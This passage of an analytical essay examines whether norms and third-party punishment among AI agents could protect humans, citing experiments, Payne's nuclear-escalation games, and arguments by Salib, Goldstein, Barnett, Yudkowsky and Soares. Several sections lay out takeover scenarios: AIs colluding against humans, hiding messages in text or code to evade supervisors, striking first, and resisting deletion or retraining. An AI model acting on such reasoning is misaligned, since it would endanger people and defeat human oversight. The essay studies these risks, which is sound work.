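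- A cooperator-punisher orders the budget meal and punishes those who don't.
- A moralist does the same, but also punishes those who fail to punish.
- An easy-going cooperator orders the budget meal and never punishes.
- A reluctant cooperator orders the expensive meal until someone punishes it, then switches to the budget meal for good. It never punishes anyone.

After each meal, a character compares its payoff, π_A, with the payoff π_B of another character picked at random. It adopts the other's strategy with probability

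1/(1 + e^(π_A − π_B)).

If the other is 2 points ahead, this is about 88%. If they are level, it is 50%.

There were six simulations of ten meals each, one for every combination of starting population and penalty.

| Penalty for each 1 the punisher loses | Two of eight start as reluctant cooperators | Three of eight start as reluctant cooperators |
|---|---|---|
| Left to the language model | Reluctant cooperators took over by the second meal | Reluctant cooperators came to dominate |
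| 3 | Cooperator-punishers and moralists both survived | Everyone became a moralist |
| 6 | Everyone became a moralist | Cooperator-punishers and moralists both survived |

Warnakulasuriya and colleagues conclude that explicit penalties support cooperation much as Boyd and Richerson predicted. The result provides little evidence about whether language models would adopt a metanorm themselves, because the characters that punished shirkers were instructed to do so. The model followed its assigned strategies without error when ordering, and a formula outside the model determined which strategies spread, so the experiment largely repeats Boyd and Richerson's calculation in a new way.

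Chance probably explains why moralists took over in one simulation and only survived in another. Once nobody orders the expensive meal, moralists and cooperator-punishers earn the same, so each has a 50% chance of copying the other. Among eight characters, either strategy can disappear by luck. The metanorm could therefore vanish while everyone was behaving well, as vengefulness can in Axelrod's game.

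The two simulations in which the model set the penalties itself may be the most informative. Those penalties were apparently too weak to stop reluctant cooperators from spreading, and a population made up only of reluctant cooperators has no one left to punish others. But with only one simulation of each kind, this result could also be due to chance.

### Imitation and incentive

One way to tell whether agents punish out of imitation or because punishing is rewarded is to change the rewards and see whether they stop. In the berry world without taboos, agents always lost points for hitting another agent and soon stopped doing it. The language models in *Outraged AI* kept punishing even when the cost was high enough to deter people. Their behaviour looks more like a habit learned from human examples, though they may also have kept punishing because the money was imaginary.

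An agent that punishes for a reward would stop when the reward stops, and it would punish the innocent if that were rewarded too. An agent that punishes by imitating people doesn't need a reward, but it may misjudge a situation unlike anything people have written about, and further training could remove the habit. It would also face the second-order free rider problem if punishing uses up something it needs.

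### Conflict between groups of agents

Artificial agents can come to favour their own group without being rewarded for it. Köster, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2025), in *Tabula rasa agents display emergent in-group behavior*, trained eight red and eight blue reinforcement learning agents on a task that rewards pairs for collecting similar items. Colour had no effect on the reward, but agents that had dealt mostly with their own colour preferred it. The preference faded with experience of the other colour. It was strongest when a wall let the two groups see each other but not interact, and it disappeared when the layout forced them to mix. The experiment tested only how agents chose partners, and they could not attack one another.

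Language-model agents may see themselves and people as separate groups. *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026) tests whether arbitrary group boundaries make agents favour their own group, and how this changes when they think the other group is human. It describes the bias as depending on what the agents believe about the other group.

How hostile a simulated society becomes also depends on the choice of model. For *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict* (2025), researchers placed 25 language-model agents in a virtual town, made their group membership visible, and privately told them about threats. Some models they tried first refused to show any hostility between groups, so the researchers used a Mistral model that could be both cooperative and hateful. They conclude that realistic threats, meaning threats to a group's safety or resources, drive conflict. With the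 models that refused, the town would have looked peaceful whatever the threats, because of how those models were trained.

Models acting as heads of state have shown much less restraint. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides announced a non-binding intention and chose their actions simultaneously from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. No model ever gave in or withdrew, though some reduced the level of violence. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. Strategic nuclear attacks were rare but did happen.

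Behaviour changed sharply depending on whether the game had a deadline. Claude Sonnet 4 won every game without a deadline but only a third of those with one. GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline and won three-quarters of those with one. A model that seems restrained in one test may therefore not be restrained in another.

If models generally escalated when threatened, punishment would be a poor deterrent. But Payne's games had only two players, so no third state could step in against an attacker, and a joint threat from several states might work better than a threat from one rival. Every game also produced a winner, which may have made concessions look like defeat.

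Adding more players would help only if some of them were independent of the attacker. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* that models of mixed human–AI societies typically treat artificial agents as independent, although agents that belong to one company may act together. If clans C, D and E always did whatever A did, no bystanders would be left to punish A.

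### People and machines in the same group

In one experiment, people cooperated equally well whether they thought a member of their group was human or a machine. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, put participants in groups of four for ten rounds. The fourth member was always a simple program, which the researchers labelled either "human" or "AI". In each round everyone received 100 tokens and decided how many to put into a common fund. The researchers multiplied the fund by 1.5 and shared it equally, so a player got back only 0.375 tokens for each token they contributed.

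The final sample was 236 people. Contributions started at around 40 to 50 tokens and fell to between 30 and 40, with almost no difference between the labels. Mutzner and colleagues ruled out an effect larger than 5 tokens in either direction, in a test they had not planned before collecting the data. About 19% of participants doubted what they were told about their group, but excluding them did not change the main result.

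Participants' limited information may explain the equality, since they learned only the group's total and never what each member gave. Whether the program contributed everything or nothing made no significant difference to how much people gave. People who barely notice how a group member behaves have little reason to care whether it is a machine. The experiment shows that people keep contributing alongside a machine, but it had no punishment, so it did not test whether they would enforce a norm on the machine's behalf.

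Other experiments have found that people cooperate less with machines than with other people, a gap called the "machine penalty". Mutzner and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Makovi and others in which participants believed that all their partners were machines. Punishment alone raised cooperation, but only punishment combined with rewards closed the gap.

A machine's conduct can also close the gap between how much people cooperate with machines and with each other. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, people exchanged messages with a new partner in each of ten rounds and knew whether it was a human or a language model. They cooperated as much with models that acted fairly as with other people, but less with models that were selfish or always cooperated.

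Machines may also gain less than people from enforcing norms. *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms* (2023) studied a small society in which some members could help others and some could punish those who refused to help. Bots gained less trust than people did, both for helping and for punishing. If the reward for punishing attackers is a better reputation, machines would therefore have less incentive than people to punish them.

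## Whether such norms could protect humans among AIs

If AI systems come to control as much wealth and force as states do, humans could become a weak group among much stronger ones. Some writers hope that a norm against killing would still protect humans, because powerful AIs would need such a norm for their own safety. No such society exists, so both sides of the debate rely on models and on analogies with human groups.

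### The hopeful argument

The argument has several authors, and its parts fit together like this:

1. Several powerful AIs exist, and none of them can defeat all the others.
2. Each AI is in danger from the others and wants protection.
3. A general ban on killing and theft, which the AIs enforce together, gives them that protection.
4. If the AIs left humans out of the ban, it would protect the AIs less well too.
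5. The AIs would therefore punish any AI that attacked humans.

In *Prefer Law to Values*, the economist Robin Hanson compares living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire to. A retiree has few skills to offer, so he mostly needs the inhabitants to respect his property. Hanson thinks humans could have a long and prosperous future if robots kept the peace with humans under the same law they used among themselves. *Seek Peace, Not Values* adds that trade, contracts, law and treaties already keep the peace between people who differ a great deal. Robots would need to communicate with humans and know what behaviour to expect from them, but they wouldn't need to share human values.

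The forum essay *Might law save us from uncaring AI?* describes how enforcement could work. A very large group commits to helping whoever is being dominated, so a strong party that attacks a weak one faces an even stronger opponent. This works as long as most of the group, weighted by power, keeps its commitment and does not decide to crush the humans instead.

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, suggests that today's AIs have an interest in a norm against harming less capable agents because they may one day be weak compared with newer AIs. Similarly, people support norms that protect the elderly partly because they expect to grow old. If an AI has a 30% chance of being defenceless next year, and would then lose 5 units without protection, giving up 1 unit now to keep the norm alive is worthwhile when 1.5δ > 1. The weight it gives to next year, δ, must therefore be above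 two-thirds. But this argument assumes that the norm can't protect old AIs without also protecting humans.

### Contracts instead of punishment

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose a different route to peace that relies mainly on trade. They consider AIs that are roughly as capable as people and misaligned, meaning the AIs pursue goals their makers don't want. Under current law, such an AI is the property of a company, which may delete or retrain it. The AI therefore has a reason to disable humans first, and humans have the same reason to act before the AI does.

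In the model, an attack is an attempt to permanently disable the other side. For humans, this includes shutting an AI down or retraining it.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Humans and AIs are in a prisoner's dilemma, so each side does best by attacking. Threatening the AIs with punishment doesn't help, because they already expect humans to destroy them.

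A legal right not to be deleted might not help either. Humans could still make AIs work for them but would have to treat them less badly. The AIs would obey if they got more than the 1,000 they could get by fighting, and humans would prefer this arrangement to leaving the AIs alone if they kept more than 3,000. If an unopposed attack were worth 5,000, a split of 1,500 for the AIs and 3,500 for humans would satisfy both. But if it were worth only 3,999, no split would, because giving the AIs more than 1,000 would leave humans with less than 3,000.

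Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI might invent a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. In their model, each exchange gives each side a payoff of 3, so after 1,667 exchanges each has gained 5,001, more than an attack would bring.

In the model, third-party punishment plays only a small part in keeping AIs from attacking humans. Courts make small exchanges possible by punishing anyone who breaks a contract. They can't enforce a promise not to destroy the other side, because they might not survive if it were broken. The model also treats all AIs as one player and all humans as another, so there are no bystanders to punish an attack. The AIs refrain from attacking because they would lose future trade, much as a village in the Upper Xingu would lose its neighbour's pots if it attacked.

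### What the contract model assumes

Salib and Goldstein leave out any preference for earlier gains over later ones, and claim that including it would in general only mean that peace needs more exchanges. That holds only for very patient players. If δ is the weight a player gives to the next exchange, the total value of trade can never exceed

3/(1 − δ),

and this is above 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. If humans and AIs trade every day, that corresponds to a weight of about 0.80 on the following year. If they trade once a year, they have to value next year almost exactly as much as this one. A risk that trade will end has the same effect as impatience. An AI that sees a 25% chance each year that humans will have nothing left to sell would do better to attack, even with daily trade.

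Contract rights also leave a problem of trust. The new game is a stag hunt, so attacking is still best against an opponent who is about to attack. Let V be the total value of trade to one side and x the chance that the other attacks at once. Keeping the peace is better only if

(V − 5,000)(1 − x) > 1,000x.

A side can accept up to an 83% risk of attack if V is 10,000, but only 9% if V is 5,100. Salib and Goldstein think that granting AIs rights would itself help by showing them that humans intend to cooperate.

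Humans would also need something to sell, possibly for a very long time. Economists say that someone has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less to do it than others would. Suppose an AI's only goal is to find prime numbers and it has too few computer chips. It might pay people to maintain its servers, even if it could do this better itself, because maintenance would use computing time that it could spend on finding primes. But if the AI is short of electricity instead, it will do better to take the power that people use.

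Comparative advantage shows that trade can be better than no contact, but not that it is better than conquest. If an AI gains 1 unit a year from human labour but could gain 10 from the land and power stations that humans occupy, trade won't protect humans unless a war would be very destructive. Salib and Goldstein accept that giving AIs legal rights would not protect humans from an AI that could win a war at almost no risk or had no use for people.

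AIs could also use what they earn to become that powerful. The article therefore suggests forbidding them to improve themselves without human oversight or to invest in weapons and political influence. Penalties would depend on how much a breach helped an AI escape control, since many dangerous breaches would do no immediate harm. Someone would have to detect and punish these breaches, but a model with only two players can't show who would do this once AIs are as strong as their regulators.

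Research on people offers some support for the idea that trade discourages violence. Salib and Goldstein cite a review that found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as with conflict, and evidence that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. But none of the groups in this research could do all the work of the group it traded with.

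### One AI or several

The hopeful argument fails if a single AI becomes dominant, because no one is left to punish it. The philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein use the term "polarity problem" for the question of whether power will end up with one AI or several.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think that building superhuman AI would probably lead to human extinction, discuss whether such norms could protect humans in *Won’t AIs need the rule of law?*. They write that one AI might make a breakthrough and use its lead to take control of the world, or several AIs might merge or build a joint successor to pursue a combination of their goals. They consider the outcome hard to predict. They count any number of copies that work towards the same end as one AI, so even a million programs might include no third party.

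A lead matters more when progress is faster. Suppose one AI is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If the power of both doubles every six months, the leader is twice as strong. If it doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as strong.

A much smaller advantage could defeat enforcement. In the five-clan example, an attacker that can halve each penalty breaks even when all three bystanders punish it. The hopeful argument therefore holds only if the AIs are independent and fairly evenly matched. Humans might achieve this for a time by building several, but they would have to keep any one from pulling ahead.

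### Whether AIs would need a general law

People value the rule of law partly because they forget things, favour their friends, and find it hard to coordinate in large numbers. *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene*, a 2024 University of Oxford lecture, argues in its abstract that agents without these limitations have less reason to value the rule of law.

AIs might also have better ways of trusting each other. *Won’t AIs need the rule of law?* suggests that they could inspect one another's minds for dishonest intentions, or redesign themselves so that others can see they are trustworthy. Two AIs that can do this could make a private agreement without needing a general ban to protect them.

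Inspection could also strengthen a general ban, because an AI that let others read its program could prove that it would carry out a threat to punish shirkers. Better ways to make binding commitments would therefore make almost any agreement between AIs more reliable, including an agreement to attack humans.

Writers also disagree about what makes people obey norms. Barnett thinks people mostly avoid fraud and violence because societies have learned to keep people from gaining by them. Cheating spreads when it benefits the cheater, as it did when students began to use ChatGPT for their schoolwork. On this view, AIs in similar circumstances should learn similar restraint, even with very different goals.

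One objection is that nearly all people care about fitting in with those they respect, and most never seriously consider murder or theft. If 99% of police officers and judges follow norms willingly, they can deal with the few who don't. If almost nobody cared about norms for their own sake, the enforcers would also need constant watching. Defenders of Barnett's view can point out that companies and states often act selfishly but still operate within laws. This comparison is only partly reassuring, because companies also try to change the laws in their favour, and the people who run them need clean air and food like everyone else.

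### Whether AIs could leave humans out

Yudkowsky and Soares think AIs could easily respect each other's property while ignoring humans' property. If a farmer takes eggs from a hen in his barn, his neighbours don't conclude that he will rob them. *Won’t AIs need the rule of law?* argues that an AI could likewise take what humans own without losing the trust of other AIs. Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose laws give most of the property and all the big decisions to mice. They predict that its human inhabitants would soon hold the real power regardless of the law.

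Barnett responds to comparisons between humans and animals by arguing that people can negotiate, trade and make agreements. These abilities matter most while AIs are close to human level. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to think so fast that humans would seem little more than statues to them, in which case being able to negotiate might not help humans much.

The five-clan example suggests a better reason for AIs to include humans in the ban, which is that the AIs might need human help to enforce it. Suppose that an attacker again gains 3, and that every uninvolved member, human or AI, gives up 1 to take 2 from the attacker. Suppose also that humans stop helping if the AIs exclude them.

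| Number of AIs | Attacker's result if the ban includes humans | Result of attacking another AI if the ban excludes them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 |
| 4 | −3 | −1 |
| 5 | −5 | −3 |

With three AIs, leaving humans out would expose the AIs to attack from one another, so each AI that fears attack has a selfish reason to defend humans. With four or more, the AIs can protect themselves without human help, so excluding humans doesn't weaken the ban. Nor does it weaken the ban if humans grow too weak. In a society of three AIs, human punishers must take more than 1 from an attacker to make any attack unprofitable. If the amount they could take fell from 2 to 1, the AIs would lose their reason to include them.

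AIs might still fear that an exception for humans would spread. If they could kill humans for being weak, the weakest AIs might be next. But they could instead exclude humans from the norm for being biological, much as European states excluded the peoples they colonised, and that boundary is much clearer than a level of ability. If people augmented their brains or copied their minds into computers, as Barnett suggests they may, the boundary might blur, and AIs would find it harder to say which humans the norm excluded.

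### Alliances against humans

Some people hope to control misaligned AIs by setting them against one another, since AIs with different goals have no loyalty to each other. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, a forum essay, argues that they would probably combine against humans instead. It describes three ways they might do so:

- Very capable AIs may come to reason in similar ways. Each could then predict that the others would join a conspiracy if it did, even if they never discussed it.
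- They could agree to build a successor whose goals are a weighted combination of their own. Humans couldn't check whether a proposed successor would serve human interests, so they couldn't join safely.
- They could hide messages to each other in ordinary text or computer code that human supervisors would fail to notice.

The essay considers all of these possible but unnecessary. It mainly argues that powerful parties usually communicate with each other faster and more often than with weak ones. Suppose two rival industrial nations want to colonise a tribe's land, and the tribe offers to help one of them trap the other. The nations hate each other more than they dislike the tribe, but they meet each other far more often than they meet the tribe. The first nation uses the plot as a bargaining chip in their other disputes, the second makes it a better offer, and they divide the land.

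With these payoffs, the AIs do better by attacking humans together than by punishing an attacker. If one of four AIs attacks humans and the other three punish it, the attacker ends up with −3 and each punisher with −1. If all four attack and share the gain of 3, each gets 0.75, and every AI that could have enforced the norm has instead taken a share of the gain.

An alliance of AIs against humans is less attractive when its members still need human help against each other. They would also have to share the gains, and an unreliable ally could seize them. A trustworthy successor AI would solve this problem, but if the AIs can't build one, the weaker members might reasonably prefer to keep humans as a counterweight to the stronger ones.

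Another reply, from a comment on the essay, is that AIs that partly share human values could form a natural coalition around protecting humans, while the rest form a coalition of necessity, as the Axis powers did in the Second World War. This is plausible, but it gives up the assumption that none of the AIs care about humans.

Barnett, following Fearon, argues that even AIs with very different goals should prefer an agreement to war. Critics reply that humans would in effect be paying extortion, and that the AIs could demand another payment the next day. If humans paid 4 units a year to avoid an attack that would cost them 5, they would have paid 8 by the second year. Such a bargain protects people only if something limits future demands.

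### Why humans and AIs may fail to agree

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies Fearon's theory to conflict between humans and AIs of roughly human-level power. He argues that the usual causes of war would be especially strong, even if both sides acted rationally.

The two sides might badly disagree about who would win. Benchmarks measure how many test questions an AI answers correctly, which is weak evidence of its chances in a war. There would be no earlier wars between humans and AIs to learn from, and the two sides might draw different conclusions from the same data. If war destroys a fifth of what they are fighting over, no agreement can satisfy both sides when their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 125%. For example, if an AI gives itself a 70% chance and humans give themselves 60%, any division would leave at least one side preferring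 war.

Rapid progress could also make humans want to fight early. Suppose an AI has a 30% chance of winning a war this year and a 70% chance from next year on, war destroys a fifth of each year's output, and the winner takes the rest. Over ten years, humans can expect 10 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 5.6 years' worth of output if they attack now. If they wait, the AI can use the threat of war to claim at least 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of output from next year. Even if humans keep everything this year, they can then expect at most 1 + 9 × 0.44 = 4.96 years' worth. Humans are therefore better off attacking now, and an AI that understands this has a reason to strike first.

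Goldstein points out that gradual changes in power are easier to bargain over than sudden ones. But AIs may gain abilities suddenly, and they may help build better AIs. Some disputes would be especially hard to settle because the agreement itself would shift power. For example, an AI would become weaker by accepting an off-switch or stronger by winning the right to improve itself.

If war did start, the two sides might be unable to limit it. People often limit wars by stopping at obvious boundaries, such as a coastline or the line between soldiers and civilians, which the economist Thomas Schelling called focal points. These work best when both sides have something similar to protect. AIs may have no civilians or cities, and their data centres may be in human cities. A side that preferred a limited war might then fight without limits because it expected the other side to.

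Goldstein's remedies include better measurement of what AIs can do, limits on how fast their abilities grow, and AI citizenship in democratic states. He also suggests giving AIs their own territory, such as Antarctica, so that both sides would have a border to respect.

Goldstein suggests building AIs with many different designs so that they find it hard to act together against humans, but this would also make it harder for them to enforce a norm by acting together against an attacker. He also thinks AIs might set up mutual protection schemes, with police to defend them from dangerous humans and other AIs. Such a force could protect humans too if they were allowed to join the scheme. But he describes it as a step towards an AI government strong enough to resist small states, so it might end up fighting humans instead.

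### Punishing an agent that can copy itself

In *Re*, a short message to a mailing list, Hanson (1996) argued that legal and military deterrence would restrain a malicious AI. In the worst case, he said, people would hunt it down and kill it, and if that threat wasn't enough, they might kill all its kin too. This is a form of collective liability, which works differently when the kin are copies of the AI.

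If an AI has 1,000 identical copies and one of them kills someone, deleting that copy removes only 0.1% of them. If they all pursue the same goal, the copy might accept its own destruction for the sake of the rest, so only a threat to all of them would deter it. Identical copies may also lack the conflict of interest that exists between raiders and the rest of their clan, in which case nobody would carry out in-group policing. Copies that have learned different things or work for different owners might be more willing to restrain each other.

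Copies also make it harder to identify the attacker. If three companies run the same model, bystanders may know which model carried out an attack but not whose copies did it. If they choose one of the three companies at random and take 6 from it, the attacker expects to lose only 2, less than the 3 it gains. Punishing all three would deter an attack, but it would also harm two innocent companies.

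Good records could reduce this problem. Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs the right to copy themselves without oversight and might require them to log how they use computing power. Regulators could also require copies of the models. These measures would make deterrence more accurate, but they depend on AIs cooperating or on humans still being able to compel them to.

### AIs that value human life

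An AI might protect people because it cares about them, whether or not doing so makes it safer. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, a forum essay responding to Hanson, distinguishes two meanings of shared values. In one sense, two people share values if each wants pleasure for themselves, which gives neither a reason to help the other. In the other, an AI would share human values by wanting humans to have what they value, and it would be far better for them than an AI that merely traded with them.

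Such an AI could also be a reliable third-party punisher. Suppose it counts losses to humans at a fraction w of its own losses, and its decision to punish would prevent an attack in which humans would lose 5. Giving up 1 to punish is worthwhile if 5w > 1, so w only has to be above 0.2. Two such AIs would be enough to make an attack unprofitable if they were certain to punish it. Humans could therefore be safe among several AIs even if some of them did not care about human life at all.

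Barnett expects AIs to adopt a norm against murdering humans unless almost all AIs are severely misaligned. He thinks such widespread misalignment is unlikely, since people will try hard to make AIs ethical. Salib and Goldstein are less confident because training can teach an AI the wrong goal. For example, an AI that earned points for hitting targets along the course in a boat-racing game learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. An AI could similarly learn to value something that coincided with human welfare during training but not afterwards.

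AIs that care about humans would also have to keep up in strength with those that don't, because two punishers can't deter an attacker strong enough to halve the penalty each one imposes.
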